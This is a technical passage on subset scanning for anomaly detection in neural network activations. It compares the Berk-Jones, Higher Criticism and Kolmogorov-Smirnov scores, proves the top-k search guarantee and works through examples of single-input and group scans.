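The numerator is the excess over the expected count. The denominator is the standard deviation of the count, which follows a binomial distribution. Whether a single p-value is at or below α is a yes-or-no outcome with variance α(1 − α), so the count for N independent p-values has variance Nα(1 − α), and its standard deviation is the square root of that. The psychologist's score is −1.5/3.45, or −0.43. Tukey suggested that a score of 2 or more would be significant.

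Donoho and Jin extended this to the maximum over α. They proved that, for large collections of independent measurements, the resulting statistic detects a rare, weak shift wherever a likelihood-ratio test given the shift's size and frequency could. This strongly supports using Higher Criticism to test a whole collection, but the proof does not cover a search over subsets.

When N is large and x is close to α, the Berk-Jones score is approximately half the square of the Higher Criticism score. For the 100 slightly unusual nodes at α = 0.2, half the square is 20.0 and the Berk-Jones score is 18.4. For the 15 extreme nodes at α = 0.005, half the square is 22.6 and the Berk-Jones score is 12.8. The approximation is worse here because the expected count is only five, and a binomial distribution with such a small mean has a longer upper tail than the bell curve. Reading the Higher Criticism score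 of 6.7 as a bell-curve deviation gives a probability of about one in 110 billion, but the binomial probability of a count of 20 or more is about one in three million.

A third option, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, omits α from the denominator:

φ_KS = (N_α − αN) / √N

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov score gives an excess of 15 nodes in 1,000 over the expected number the same value at every threshold α, although this excess is 6.7 standard deviations at α = 0.005 and less than one at α = 0.5. It is therefore poorly suited to anomalies that produce a few very small p-values. The Berk-Jones, Higher Criticism and Kolmogorov-Smirnov scores all count as zero when the observed share of p-values at or below α does not exceed α.

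The choice of statistic can change which set scores highest:

| Set | Berk-Jones | Higher Criticism | Kolmogorov-Smirnov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both nodes in the example, α = 0.2 | 0.595 | 1.237 | 0.495 |
| First node alone, α = 0.2 | 0.583 | 1.250 | 0.500 |
| One node with a p-value of 0.001, α = 0.001 | 6.9 | 31.6 | 1.0 |
| 20 nodes with p-values at or below 0.05, α = 0.05 | 59.9 | 19.5 | 4.2 |

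Scores are comparable only within the same column. Higher Criticism ranks a single node with a p-value of 0.001 above a group of 20 nodes at or below 0.05, and Berk-Jones does the reverse. When all the nodes in a set are significant, the Berk-Jones score grows in proportion to the number of nodes, while the Higher Criticism score grows only with the square root of that number, so Berk-Jones is better suited to a method meant to find groups.

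Higher Criticism gives very small p-values a lot of weight, which also makes its scores erratic for normal data. Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, simulated sets of 1,000 independent uniform p-values. The highest 1% of scores exceeded 10.1, and the highest 0.1% exceeded 30.3. When they ignored thresholds at or below 1/N, these figures fell to 3.95 and 5.03, and they often recommend this version. A network scan with 999 background inputs cannot produce a p-value below 0.001, which prevents the worst of these scores for a full layer of 1,000 nodes but not for a small subset, as the single node in the table shows.

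Direct comparisons on real data are limited. McFowland and colleagues report that Berk-Jones did better than Higher Criticism on some of their detection tasks, which involved tables of records rather than neural networks.

### Three properties the search needs

McFowland and colleagues require φ to have three properties, which make it possible to find the highest-scoring set without trying every set:

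1. It rises as N_α rises.
2. It falls as N or α rises.
3. It is convex, meaning that its value midway between two points is never more than the average of its values at those points.

The first two properties follow from comparing the observed count with the expected count αN. A set is more anomalous when it has a larger number of significant p-values, and less so when its expected count is higher. McFowland and colleagues justify convexity by arguing that a larger set should score higher than a smaller one with the same ratio of observed to expected counts. At α = 0.2, the Berk-Jones score is 1.05 for four significant nodes out of ten and 10.5 for 40 out of 100.

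The unclipped Berk-Jones formula has the first property only where the observed share exceeds α. Its derivative with respect to N_α is

ln[x(1 − α) / (α(1 − x))]

which is positive when x is greater than α and negative when x is smaller. The second property also fails below α. Setting the score to zero there makes it flat instead of letting it move in the wrong direction, and this is enough for the search.

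The 2013 paper does not state the convexity condition precisely enough. McFowland, Somanchi and Neill specify that φ must be jointly convex in N_α and N for a fixed α. Berk-Jones meets this condition, but Higher Criticism does not, although McFowland and colleagues list it as convex. At α = 0.2, sets of one, two and three nodes that are all significant have Higher Criticism scores of 2.00, 2.83 and 3.46. Convexity would require the middle score to be at most 2.73, the average of the other two.

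The search still works for Higher Criticism because half its square is convex. McFowland, Somanchi and Neill show that at a fixed α, Higher Criticism and Kolmogorov-Smirnov both increase with this half-square, so a set that maximises one of the three maximises the others. The two statistics can therefore have different best sets only if they reach their maxima at different thresholds.

### Which parts depend on independence

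The nodes of a real layer are not independent, but the expected count αN(S) is still correct for a fixed set. The three properties also hold, because they depend on the formula for φ and not on the distribution of the p-values. The observed share x is still an unbiased estimate of the average probability that a node in a fixed set is significant, but the dependence makes it less precise.

The likelihood interpretation requires independent p-values because its derivation multiplies their densities. If an upsampling layer repeats every activation four times, N and N_α both quadruple. The Berk-Jones score for the 15 extreme nodes then rises from 12.8 to 51, and the Higher Criticism score doubles from 6.7 to 13.4. The Chernoff bound also requires independence, so it fails here too.

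The denominator of Higher Criticism is also wrong when nodes are dependent, and in a wide layer even a small correlation has a large effect. Suppose a layer has 1,000 nodes, and the indicators of whether each node is significant at α = 0.005 have a correlation of 0.01 for every pair. The variance of the number of significant nodes is then 1 + 999 × 0.01, or about 11, times the binomial variance, and the standard deviation rises from 2.2 to 7.4. An excess of 15 nodes over the expected 5 is then 2.0 standard deviations instead of 6.7.

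P-value ranges, by contrast, can make the denominator too large in a layer with many ties. A node whose output never changes adds exactly α to the count for every input, so it adds no variance, but the formula still includes α(1 − α) for it. Correlation between nodes can offset this by raising the true variance.

An operator should therefore use both statistics only to rank sets, and take the false-alarm rate from the comparison with other normal inputs.

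## Finding the highest-scoring set without trying every set

The score of one set can be calculated with a single formula, but a layer has too many sets to score them all. Each node is either in a set or out of it, so J nodes have 2^J subsets. Ten nodes have 1,024 subsets, which a computer can score in an instant. One hundred nodes have about 10^30, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion sets per second. The network that Speakman and colleagues scanned in 2018 had 96,800 nodes, so the number of its subsets has 29,140 digits.

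Knowing in advance how many nodes are anomalous would not help much, because a layer of 1,000 nodes has about 7 × 10^32 sets of 15 nodes.

One way to avoid trying every set is a greedy search, which starts from some set and adds or removes one node at a time for as long as the score rises. It is fast, but it can stop at a set that no single change improves even though a better set exists. McFowland and colleagues make this objection to an earlier method for tabular data. In a detector, an unreliable search also adds noise to the scores, because some inputs get lower scores than they should.

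At a fixed threshold α, a set's score depends only on its size, N(S), and its number of significant p-values, N_α(S). Subset scanning therefore finds the exact maximum by considering only the largest possible N_α(S) for each size.

### Ranking nodes by priority

A node's priority at threshold α is the share of its p-value range at or below α. A node with a single p-value has priority 1 if that p-value is at or below α and 0 otherwise. In a scan of several inputs, a node has one p-value or range per input, and its priority is the average of these shares. For a single input, N_α(S) is the sum of the priorities of the nodes in S.

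If the scan ranks the J nodes from highest to lowest priority, the first k nodes form a highest-scoring set for some k between 1 and J. This is the top-k guarantee, which Neill named the linear-time subset scanning property.

The proof for a fixed α and a fixed size k takes three steps:

1. Take any set S of k nodes that is not the top k. It must leave out some node b from the top k and include some node a from outside the top k. The priority of b is at least as high as that of a.
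2. Replace a with b. The size of the set is still k, and N_α(S) changes by the priority of b minus the priority of a, which is zero or more. Since the score never falls when N_α rises and the size stays the same, the new set scores at least as high as the old one.
3. Repeat. Each swap brings in one more node from the top k, so after at most k swaps the set is the top k. The score has not fallen at any point, so no set of k nodes beats the top k.

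If the best set has k nodes, the top k nodes in the ranking score at least as high. The scan therefore has to score only J sets at each threshold: the first node, the first two, and so on up to all J. The order of nodes with equal priority does not affect the result, because swapping one for another leaves N_α unchanged.

The proof requires only that the score not fall as N_α rises, so it covers Berk-Jones, Higher Criticism and Kolmogorov-Smirnov. It assumes nothing about the p-values, so a scan with a contaminated background set still finds the highest-scoring set exactly, although that score may not be good evidence of an anomaly.

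The guarantee requires only the best set overall, but the proof also identifies the best set of each size. Neill calls this the strong form of the property. It allows an operator to limit the set to, say, 50 nodes by stopping at the fiftieth in the ranking. The operator can also subtract a penalty that depends only on the set's size, because this does not change which set of each size is best. Neill suggests such penalties because far more subsets contain about half the nodes than contain only a few, which biases an unpenalised search towards medium-sized sets.

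### Which thresholds to try

The score is the maximum over both sets and thresholds α. The order of the two searches does not matter, because either order finds the largest value among all pairs of a set and a threshold. The scan can therefore fix a threshold, find the best set for it, and move on to the next.

The threshold α can take any value between 0 and α_max, but only a limited number of values can give the maximum score. With single p-values, no node becomes significant while α is between one observed p-value and the next, so N_α(S) stays constant. The expected count αN(S) rises with α, so the score falls or stays at zero. The best threshold is therefore always one of the observed p-values.

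With p-value ranges, N_α(S) also rises between thresholds, so the argument needs convexity. Each node adds 0 to the count until α reaches the lower end of its range, then an amount that grows linearly, and then 1 from the upper end onwards. The slope of N_α(S) therefore increases at lower ends and decreases at upper ends. Between two neighbouring upper ends the slope never decreases, so N_α(S) is convex there and its graph lies on or below the straight line joining its values at those two points.

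McFowland and colleagues combine this with the properties of φ. At a threshold between two neighbouring upper ends, the count is at most the value on the straight line, so the score is at most the score on the line. Because φ is convex, the score on the line is at most the larger of the scores at the two ends. The maximum must therefore lie at an upper end, or at α_max if that comes first.

The two nodes with ranges of 0.06 to 0.26 and 0.12 to 0.32 illustrate the result. Their joint Berk-Jones score is 1.53 at α = 0.26 and 2.28 at α = 0.32. Halfway between, at α = 0.29, the score is 1.81, which is lower than at 0.32, so a scan that tries only the upper ends of the two ranges still finds the pair's highest score.

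An implementation that uses ranges has to include α_max among the thresholds. If α_max is 0.2, both upper ends are above the limit, but the pair still scores 0.595 at 0.2. Testing only the upper ends would give a score of zero.

Here the score must be jointly convex in α and N_α for a set of fixed size. Berk-Jones meets this requirement because the Kullback-Leibler divergence is jointly convex in its two arguments. Higher Criticism does not, but the reasoning again works for its square.

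Some implementations use a fixed list of thresholds instead, as Wang and colleagues do. This saves time but can lower the score. For example, 20 nodes with p-values of 0.0011 score 136 at a threshold of 0.0011 but only 124 at 0.002, the next value in their list. This barely affects detection if the operator scans the normal inputs with the same list, though the scan may report a different set of nodes.

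### Why the ranking can change with the threshold

With p-value ranges, the order of the nodes depends on α, so the scan has to rank them again at each threshold. Suppose there are four nodes with four background activations each, so M + 1 is 5. Node A's activation is above all four of its background values, and node B's is above three and below one. Node C's is tied with three and above the fourth, and node D's is tied with two and below the other two.

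| Node | p-value range | Priority at α = 0.2 | Priority at α = 0.4 | Priority at α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 to 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| D | 0.4 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |

At α = 0.2, node C ranks above node B because a quarter of C's wide range lies below the threshold and none of B's does. At α = 0.4, B's whole range lies below the threshold, so B ranks above C.

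With α_max at 0.8, the scan scores four sets at each of three thresholds:

| Threshold | Ranking | Top 1 | Top 2 | Top 3 | All 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | A, C, B, D | 1.61 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| 0.4 | A, B, C, D | 0.92 | 1.83 | 1.19 | 0.41 |
| 0.8 | A, B, C, D | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.21 |

The best set is A and B at α = 0.4, with a Berk-Jones score of 1.83. An implementation that ranked the nodes only once, at α = 0.2, would never score A and B together without C, so it would report node A alone, with a score of 1.61.

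### Running time

At each threshold, the scan computes J priorities, sorts them and scores J sets. Scoring is fast because each set adds one node to the previous set, so the scan only has to add that node's priority to a running total and apply the formula. Sorting takes the most time, and it needs a number of comparisons proportional to J log J. The whole scan therefore takes time proportional to the number of thresholds times J log J.

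In the tables that McFowland and colleagues studied, the number of thresholds tended to grow with the number of records when the search had no further constraints. In a network scan, the background set limits the number of thresholds, because the upper end of every p-value range is a multiple of 1/(M + 1). At most α_max × (M + 1) different values can therefore lie at or below α_max.

With 9,000 background inputs and an α_max of 0.05, the scan tries at most 450 upper ends and α_max itself. For 96,800 nodes, that means scoring about 44 million sets and running 451 sorts of about 1.6 million comparisons each. An ordinary computer can do this in minutes at most. Adding one node to the layer adds at most 451 sets to this scan but would double the work of an exhaustive search.

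### One input with single p-values

The search is much simpler when the scan examines one input and each node has a single p-value. At a given threshold, each node's priority is then 1 if its p-value is significant and 0 otherwise, so the significant nodes rank first.

Suppose m nodes have p-values at or below α. A set of k of these nodes has a Berk-Jones score of k ln(1/α), which rises with k until the set contains all m. Adding any other node increases N but not N_α, so the score falls. The best set at threshold α therefore consists of exactly those m nodes.

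Only observed p-values can be the best threshold. Let p_(k) be the k-th smallest p-value. At α = p_(k), at least k nodes are significant, and exactly k if no other node has the same p-value. The score of the best set overall is

max over k of k ln(1/p_(k)), for p_(k) at or below α_max

Unlike the general search, this formula requires only one ranking, because sorting the nodes by p-value puts the significant ones first at every threshold. Cintas and colleagues give the resulting algorithm in pseudo-code. With Berk-Jones as the score, its steps are:

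1. Compute the p-value of each node for the tested input.
2. Discard every p-value above α_max. If none is left, the score is zero.
3. Sort the remaining p-values from smallest to largest.
4. For k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, compute k ln(1/p_(k)) and remember the largest value so far.
5. Return that score, the p-value at which it occurred, and all nodes with p-values up to and including it.

Nodes with tied p-values need no special treatment. If the third and fourth p-values are equal, the score for k = 4 is higher than the score for k = 3, so the scan never selects one of these nodes without the other.

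The scan has to continue after the score first drops, because adding more nodes can raise it again. For example, if three nodes have p-values of 0.001, 0.049 and 0.05, adding them in that order gives scores of 6.9, 6.0 and 9.0. Stopping at the second node would miss the highest-scoring set, which contains all three.

The count N_α has to include p-values equal to the threshold α. Cintas and colleagues describe N_α as the number of p-values less than α, but their pseudo-code counts all k nodes as significant when α is the largest p-value among them. An implementation that followed the description literally would leave out the node whose p-value sets the threshold, so any input with only one p-value under α_max would score zero.

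For 96,800 nodes, the single sort needs about 1.6 million comparisons, and fewer if the program first discards the p-values above α_max. If α_max is 0.05, about 4,840 p-values remain for a normal input. This speed is a reason to give each node a single p-value, either the upper end of its range or a random draw from it.

If the J p-values of a normal input are spread evenly between 0 and 1, p_(k) is about k/J and the score k ln(1/p_(k)) is about k ln(J/k). This is largest when k is J/e, or about 37% of the nodes. With α_max below 0.37, a scan of a normal input will therefore usually report nearly all nodes with p-values up to α_max. An implementation that regularly reports only two or three nodes for normal inputs in a wide layer probably has a mistake in the p-values or the score.

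### Eight nodes worked by hand

Suppose a layer has eight nodes, the background set has 99 inputs, and the tested input's p-values are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.20, 0.45, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95. Eight nodes have 255 non-empty subsets, but the scan scores only eight of them. The table has no limit on the threshold, so that all eight scored sets appear.

When every node in a set is significant, the other two statistics also become simpler. Higher Criticism is

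(k − αk) / √(kα(1 − α)) = √(k(1 − α)/α)

and Kolmogorov-Smirnov is (1 − α)√k.

| k | Threshold p_(k) | Berk-Jones | Higher Criticism | Kolmogorov-Smirnov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 9.95 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 7.82 | 9.90 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 10.52 | 9.85 | 1.68 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 6.44 | 4.00 | 1.60 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 3.99 | 2.47 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 3.06 | 2.00 | 0.98 |
| 7 | 0.80 | 1.56 | 1.32 | 0.53 |
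| 8 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.14 |

The first three nodes form the highest-scoring set under Berk-Jones, with a score of 3 ln(1/0.03), or 10.52. Adding the fourth node would change the score to 4 ln(1/p_(4)), which exceeds 10.52 only if p_(4) is below about 0.072, and the fourth node's p-value is too high for that.

Scoring the whole layer as one set gives a much lower result. Its best threshold is also 0.03, where three of the eight p-values are significant and the observed share is 0.375:

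8 × [0.375 ln(0.375/0.03) + 0.625 ln(0.625/0.97)] = 5.38

Including the five ordinary nodes cuts the score roughly in half, from 10.52 to 5.38. But a normal input's score also rises when the scan can drop its ordinary nodes, so the higher score alone does not show that the search detects anomalies better.

Higher Criticism selects the first node alone, but by a margin of only 0.05. If one more background input had produced an activation as large as the tested one at that node, the node's p-value would be 0.02 instead of 0.01. Higher Criticism would then select the first two nodes, while Berk-Jones would still select the same three with the same score. This stability favours Berk-Jones when the reported set matters as well as the score.

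Kolmogorov-Smirnov also selects the first three nodes, but its score for four is nearly as high even though the fourth p-value is 0.20.

An example this small is useful for testing software. A program can score all 255 subsets at every observed p-value and check that the best result matches the one from the ranked search. Repeating the test with random p-value ranges would show whether the software mistakenly ranks the nodes only once.

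### Scanning units of unequal size

The swap argument requires every node to contribute the same number of p-values. This condition fails if the scan must include or exclude whole filters of a convolutional network. A filter has one node for each image position where the network applies it, so filters in different layers can have very different numbers of nodes.

Suppose that, at α = 0.05, a small filter has 3 significant nodes out of 4 and a large one has 30 out of 100. A filter's priority is the proportion of its nodes that are significant, so the small filter ranks first, with 0.75 against 0.30. But its Berk-Jones score is only 6.8, while the large filter scores 32.4. The best single filter is not the one with the highest priority, so the strong form of the guarantee fails. The two filters together score 37.5, so the best set overall is still a top-k set.

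Neill proved that this weaker result holds whenever the score is convex in N_α and N. Suppose the best set includes filter a but leaves out filter b, whose proportion of significant nodes is at least as high. The proof compares two changes to the set, removing a and adding b. An average of the two changed sets, weighted to match the original set's size, has at least as many significant nodes as the original, so it scores at least as high. By convexity, one of the two changed sets scores at least as high as the average, and therefore at least as high as the original.

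Repeating this step removes every gap in the ranking without lowering the score, which leaves a top-k set. The result applies directly to Berk-Jones, and to Higher Criticism through its square. It no longer holds with an arbitrary limit or penalty on the number of filters, because handling those would require knowing the best set of each size.

### When the guarantee lapses

The top-k guarantee assumes that any combination of nodes is allowed. Cintas and colleagues allow any combination, so the guarantee applies fully to their scans. The guarantee covers a search over nodes for fixed inputs, or over inputs for fixed nodes, but not a joint search over both.

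Some restrictions preserve the guarantee. If the operator wants the anomalous nodes to lie close together in the image, the program can run a separate scan within each neighbourhood and keep the best result. Each scan is exact within its neighbourhood, so the overall result is exact too. Neill uses this approach for maps, with one neighbourhood around each place.

The guarantee would fail if the score depended on how strongly the nodes in a set are correlated. Replacing one node with another would then change the correlations as well as N_α, so a higher priority would no longer ensure a higher score. This is a practical reason to keep a score that ignores dependence and to account for correlation afterwards by comparing with normal inputs.

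Checking only the top k nodes for each k is also no longer guaranteed to find the highest-scoring set if the nodes must be connected. An operator might link nodes at neighbouring image positions and accept only sets in which a chain of links joins every node to every other, which would rule out scattered chance findings. The top k nodes may not be connected, and the highest-scoring connected set may need an ordinary node to link anomalous ones.

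Neill demonstrates the problem with four places joined in a Y, and the same layout works for nodes. Suppose nodes A, B and D are each linked only to a central node C. A and B have p-values of 0.01, D has 0.5 and C has 0.9. The best connected set is A, B and C, with a Berk-Jones score of 7.31 at α = 0.01. A search that ranks the nodes by p-value and splits each top-k set into its connected pieces considers only the single nodes A, B and D and the full set of four. Its best score is 6.46, from the full set.

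On real data such a search can do much worse. Speakman, McFowland and Neill (2015), in *Scalable Detection of Anomalous Patterns With Connectivity Constraints*, tested one, the upper level set scan, on emergency department visits in Allegheny County. It found the highest-scoring connected set only 1.1% of the time, and 14.2% of the time the set it found scored less than half the maximum.

GraphScan is an exact algorithm for finding the highest-scoring connected set. It builds connected sets one node at a time and uses two rules to skip most of them. First, it discards a set if one of its nodes could be removed without disconnecting the rest and a neighbouring node outside the set has equal or higher priority, because either removing the first node or adding the second would not lower the score. Second, it uses the top-k guarantee to calculate the best score that any extension of a partly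 built set could reach if its nodes did not have to be connected. If that score is no higher than that of the best connected set found so far, GraphScan skips all extensions of the partly built set.

With these rules, GraphScan was over 450,000 times faster than an exhaustive search over connected sets for neighbourhoods of 30 places, and the exhaustive search was infeasible for larger ones. But GraphScan's running time is still exponential in the worst case. Speakman and colleagues estimate that on the hospital data the time grew by a factor of about 1.2 for each additional place, compared with 2 for a search without the rules. At a factor of 1.2, a layer of 1,000 nodes would take on the order of 10^79 steps.

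The rate depends heavily on the pattern of links. GraphScan was slowest on random graphs with just enough links to join all the nodes. On 200-node random graphs where each possible link was present with probability 0.05, it took 135 seconds on average, excluding the 2.2% of graphs that took more than an hour. The search is faster with more links because the connection requirement rules out fewer sets. If every node is linked to every other, the requirement has no effect and the top-k guarantee applies again.

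Wu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient Nonparametric Subgraph Detection using Tree Shaped Priors*, give a theoretical reason to expect that no exact method will be fast on every graph. They divide the search into smaller problems, each of which asks for the connected set with the most significant nodes and at most a given number of ordinary ones. These problems are NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the number of nodes, and most experts believe that none exists. The argument covers both Berk-Jones and Higher Criticism, but it does not fully prove that the original search is hard, because a method could in principle find the best score over all the smaller problems without solving each one.

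An exact search is feasible if the links form a tree, a graph with no closed loops. Wu and colleagues solve that case in time proportional to the number of thresholds times the cube of the number of nodes. For other graphs, they replace the links with a tree and search the tree, which may miss the best connected set. Wang and colleagues list several other approximate methods. One of them comes within a chosen margin of the maximum score, but its running time still grows exponentially with the size of the best connected set.

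## Scanning a group of inputs together

A scan of a single input cannot find an anomaly that is too weak to make that input stand out by itself. Such an anomaly may still affect the same nodes in many inputs, for instance when an attacker alters a series of images in the same way. A scan of a batch of inputs can look for nodes that are significant unusually often across several of them.

Suppose an attack affects 20 of the 1,000 nodes in a layer and raises each one's probability of being significant (having a p-value at or below 0.05) from 5% to 30%. An altered input then has 55 significant nodes on average instead of 50, an increase of less than one standard deviation even if the nodes are independent. But in a batch of 100 inputs, half of them altered, an affected node is significant in 17 or 18 inputs on average, and an ordinary node in five. Only about one ordinary node in 100,000 would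 be significant in 17 or more. Correlation between nodes does not change this figure, because the figure describes a single node across separate inputs.

Scanning a group also makes the reported nodes more trustworthy. In the earlier attack on 15 nodes, those 15 would be significant again in a second altered input, while most of the nodes that were significant by chance would not.

McFowland and colleagues tested group scanning on customs records. They inserted ten copies of one shipment into a batch of 1,000 records and redrew one attribute at random in each copy. Their scan distinguished batches with such a group from batches without one with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for a detector that scored each record separately and averaged the scores over the batch. Both methods were tested on the same batches, but the test favours group scanning because the ten records started out identical.

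### Priorities for inputs and nodes

The p-values of a batch form a table with a row for each input and a column for each node. The scan looks for a set S, formed by choosing some of the inputs and some of the nodes. S contains every p-value where a chosen row meets a chosen column, whether or not it is significant, so if S has three inputs and five nodes, N(S) is 15.

If the inputs are fixed, a node's priority is the proportion of its p-values, across the chosen inputs, that are at or below α. Every node contributes the same number of p-values, so the top-k guarantee applies as before. If the nodes are fixed, an input's priority is the proportion of its p-values, across the chosen nodes, that are at or below α. McFowland and colleagues rank by the count instead of the proportion, which gives the same order.

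Sorting the p-values once is enough for a single input but not for a group. One node might be significant in three of ten inputs at α = 0.01 and five at α = 0.05, while another is significant in two at the first threshold and eight at the second. The ranking of nodes therefore changes with the threshold, even when each p-value is a single number rather than a range, so the scan has to sort them again at each threshold.

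### Alternating between inputs and nodes

Since the top-k guarantee does not cover a joint search, the scan alternates between the two sides of the table:

1. Choose a starting set of inputs at random.
2. Find the highest-scoring set of nodes for the current inputs, trying every threshold.
3. Find the highest-scoring set of inputs for the current nodes, again trying every threshold.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the score stops rising.

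The search can equally well start from a random set of nodes, just as McFowland and colleagues' version starts from a random set of attributes. The pseudo-code in *Pattern Detection in the Activation Space for Identifying Synthesized Content* draws random sets of both images and nodes, but its first step replaces the random set of images, so only the random nodes affect the result.

The score cannot fall, because each step can keep the current set. There are finitely many possible sets, so the search must eventually stop.

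### A four-by-four example

Suppose a batch has four inputs, the layer has four nodes, and α is fixed at 0.1. In this table, 1 marks a significant p-value:

| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the search starts from inputs 1 to 3, node 1 has priority 1, node 2 has 2/3, node 4 has 1/3 and node 3 has 0. The scan computes the Berk-Jones score of each top-k set, then does the same for inputs, and so on:

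| Fixed | Ranking | Top 1 | Top 2 | Top 3 | All 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs 1, 2, 3 | Nodes 1, 2, 4, 3 | 6.91 | 8.91 | 8.40 | 6.13 |
| Nodes 1, 2 | Inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4.61 | 9.21 | 8.91 | 6.54 |
| Inputs 1, 2 | Nodes 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4.61 | 9.21 | 5.60 | 4.09 |

The first step selects nodes 1 and 2, where five of the six p-values are significant:

6 × [(5/6) ln((5/6)/0.1) + (1/6) ln((1/6)/0.9)] = 8.91

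The second step drops input 3, which is significant at only one of these two nodes. All four remaining p-values are significant, so the score is 4 ln(1/0.1), or 9.21. The third step selects the same nodes, so the search stops.

If the search starts from input 4 alone, only node 3 is significant, and the score is ln(1/0.1), or 2.30. Adding any other node would lower the score to 1.02. Input 4 is also the only input that is significant at node 3, so the search stops at a single cell of the table. Each step finds the exact maximum with either the inputs or the nodes held fixed, but reaching the better set would require changing the input and the node at the same time.

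The search can reach the highest score even from a poor starting set. From input 3 alone, it selects nodes 1 and 4, then inputs 1 to 3, then nodes 1 and 2, and finally inputs 1 and 2. Of the 15 possible starting sets of inputs, only input 4 alone fails to reach 9.21, the highest score among all 225 combinations of inputs and nodes.

### Random restarts

The usual remedy for a bad start is to run the search from many random starting sets and keep the highest-scoring result. If one start in ten leads to the best set, 50 independent starts all miss it only 0.5% of the time, but this rises to about 60% if only one start in a hundred does. The operator does not know what fraction of starts lead to the best set, but if many restarts end at the same highest-scoring set, the search is less likely to have missed a better one.

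Adding the whole batch as a starting set also helps. In the example with 20 affected nodes, a random half of the layer contains 500 nodes, about ten of them affected, so an altered input has on average only 27.5 significant nodes, compared with 25 for a normal one. The first choice of inputs is then little better than a guess. Starting with all 100 inputs makes the affected nodes stand out immediately.

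McFowland and colleagues used 50 restarts, and the search stopped after fewer than three rounds on average. They checked the scores against the true maximum, which they found by trying every set of attributes and computing the best set of records for each. The alternating search came within 2% of the true maximum at least 98% of the time. A version that searched only among similar records found the exact maximum in all 100 data sets of each size tested.

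These tables had at most 16 attributes, because the exact search took too long on larger ones. A layer with thousands of nodes has far more local optima where the search can get stuck, so this evidence does not show that 50 restarts are enough for a network.

For a small batch, the operator can avoid the problem by trying every set of inputs. Twelve inputs have only 4,095 non-empty subsets, and the top-k guarantee gives the best nodes for each, so the result is exact for any number of nodes.

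### Running time

For n inputs and J nodes, each round takes time proportional to the number of thresholds times (nJ + n log n + J log J). The first term comes from adding up the significant p-values and the other two from sorting. The total time is the time per round multiplied by the number of rounds and by the number of restarts. With 1,000 inputs, 10,000 nodes, 50 thresholds, three rounds and 50 restarts, the scan makes at most about 150 billion additions, which takes an ordinary computer a few minutes.

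McFowland and colleagues found that running time grew roughly in proportion to both the number of records and the number of attributes. A greedy method they used for comparison took about a week on a single test set of 10,000 records.

*Pattern Detection in the Activation Space* gives times for one convolutional layer on a desktop computer, including the calculation of p-values:

| Images in the batch | Scan time in seconds |
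|---|---|
| 1 | 62 |
| 10 | 78 |
| 100 | 94 |
| 1,000 | 249 |

Scanning a thousand images takes only four times as long as scanning one, so most of the 62 seconds must be spent on work that does not depend on the number of images. A program that scans images one at a time should do that work once and store the result.

### Judging the returned inputs

A group scan returns a score for the whole batch, a set of inputs and a set of nodes. If a researcher knows which inputs are anomalous, two proportions measure how well the scan picked them out:

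- **Precision** is the proportion of the returned inputs that are anomalous.
- **Recall** is the proportion of the anomalous inputs that the scan returned.

If inputs 1 to 3 in the four-by-four example were the anomalous ones, returning inputs 1 and 2 would give a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3. Returning the whole batch always gives a recall of 1, so neither figure means much without the other. Precision also needs a baseline, because inputs picked at random from a batch that is 90% anomalous have a precision of about 0.9.

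For a group scan, the AUROC is the probability that a batch containing anomalies scores higher than a batch of normal inputs, so it is not directly comparable with the AUROC for single inputs. If single-input scores follow bell curves of equal width and have an AUROC of 0.75, averaging them over batches of 100, half of them anomalous, would give an AUROC above 0.999. With ten anomalous inputs per batch, it would be 0.75 again. A high AUROC for batches therefore does not prove that searching for shared nodes helped, unless it is compared with a baseline that uses the single-input scores from the same batches, as in the customs test.

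### The proportion of anomalous inputs

Speakman et al. found that detection power rose with the proportion of altered images in the batch. The Berk-Jones score may explain why. In the example with 20 affected nodes, about 30% of the p-values in the anomalous set are at or below 0.05, so each altered input adds about 6.5 to the set's score. Ten altered inputs score 65 and fifty score 324. A single normal input with 50 significant nodes scores 150, so the scan would not return a pattern shared by only ten inputs. At least 24 altered inputs would have to share the pattern to outscore that one normal input, and combinations of normal inputs can score higher still.

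The proportion also affects which inputs the scan returns. The table below compares results from two studies. *Pattern Detection in the Activation Space* scanned generated faces mixed with real ones. Rateike and colleagues scanned two kinds of text in layer 24 of OPT, using separate upper-tail and lower-tail scans. The last column is calculated from the published averages.

| Anomalous inputs | Proportion of batch | Precision | Recall | Share of normal inputs returned |
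|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated faces | 50% | 0.94 | 0.90 | 6% |
| Generated faces | 20% | 0.76 | 0.91 | 7% |
| Generated faces | 10% | 0.48 | 0.94 | 11% |
| Stereotypes | 50% | 0.88 | 0.93 | 13% |
| Stereotypes | 20% | 0.27 | 0.61 | 41% |
| Stereotypes | 10% | 0.10 | 0.38 | 39% |
| Toxic text | 50% | 0.75 | 0.21 | 7% |
| Toxic text | 20% | 0.32 | 0.46 | 27% |
| Toxic text | 10% | 0.15 | 0.43 | 28% |

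Precision falls partly because a batch with fewer anomalies has more normal inputs that the scan can return by mistake. For the faces, this alone would reduce precision from 0.94 to about 0.64 if the scan kept returning 90% of the generated images and 6% of the real ones. Precision drops further, to 0.48, because the scan returns a larger share of the real images.

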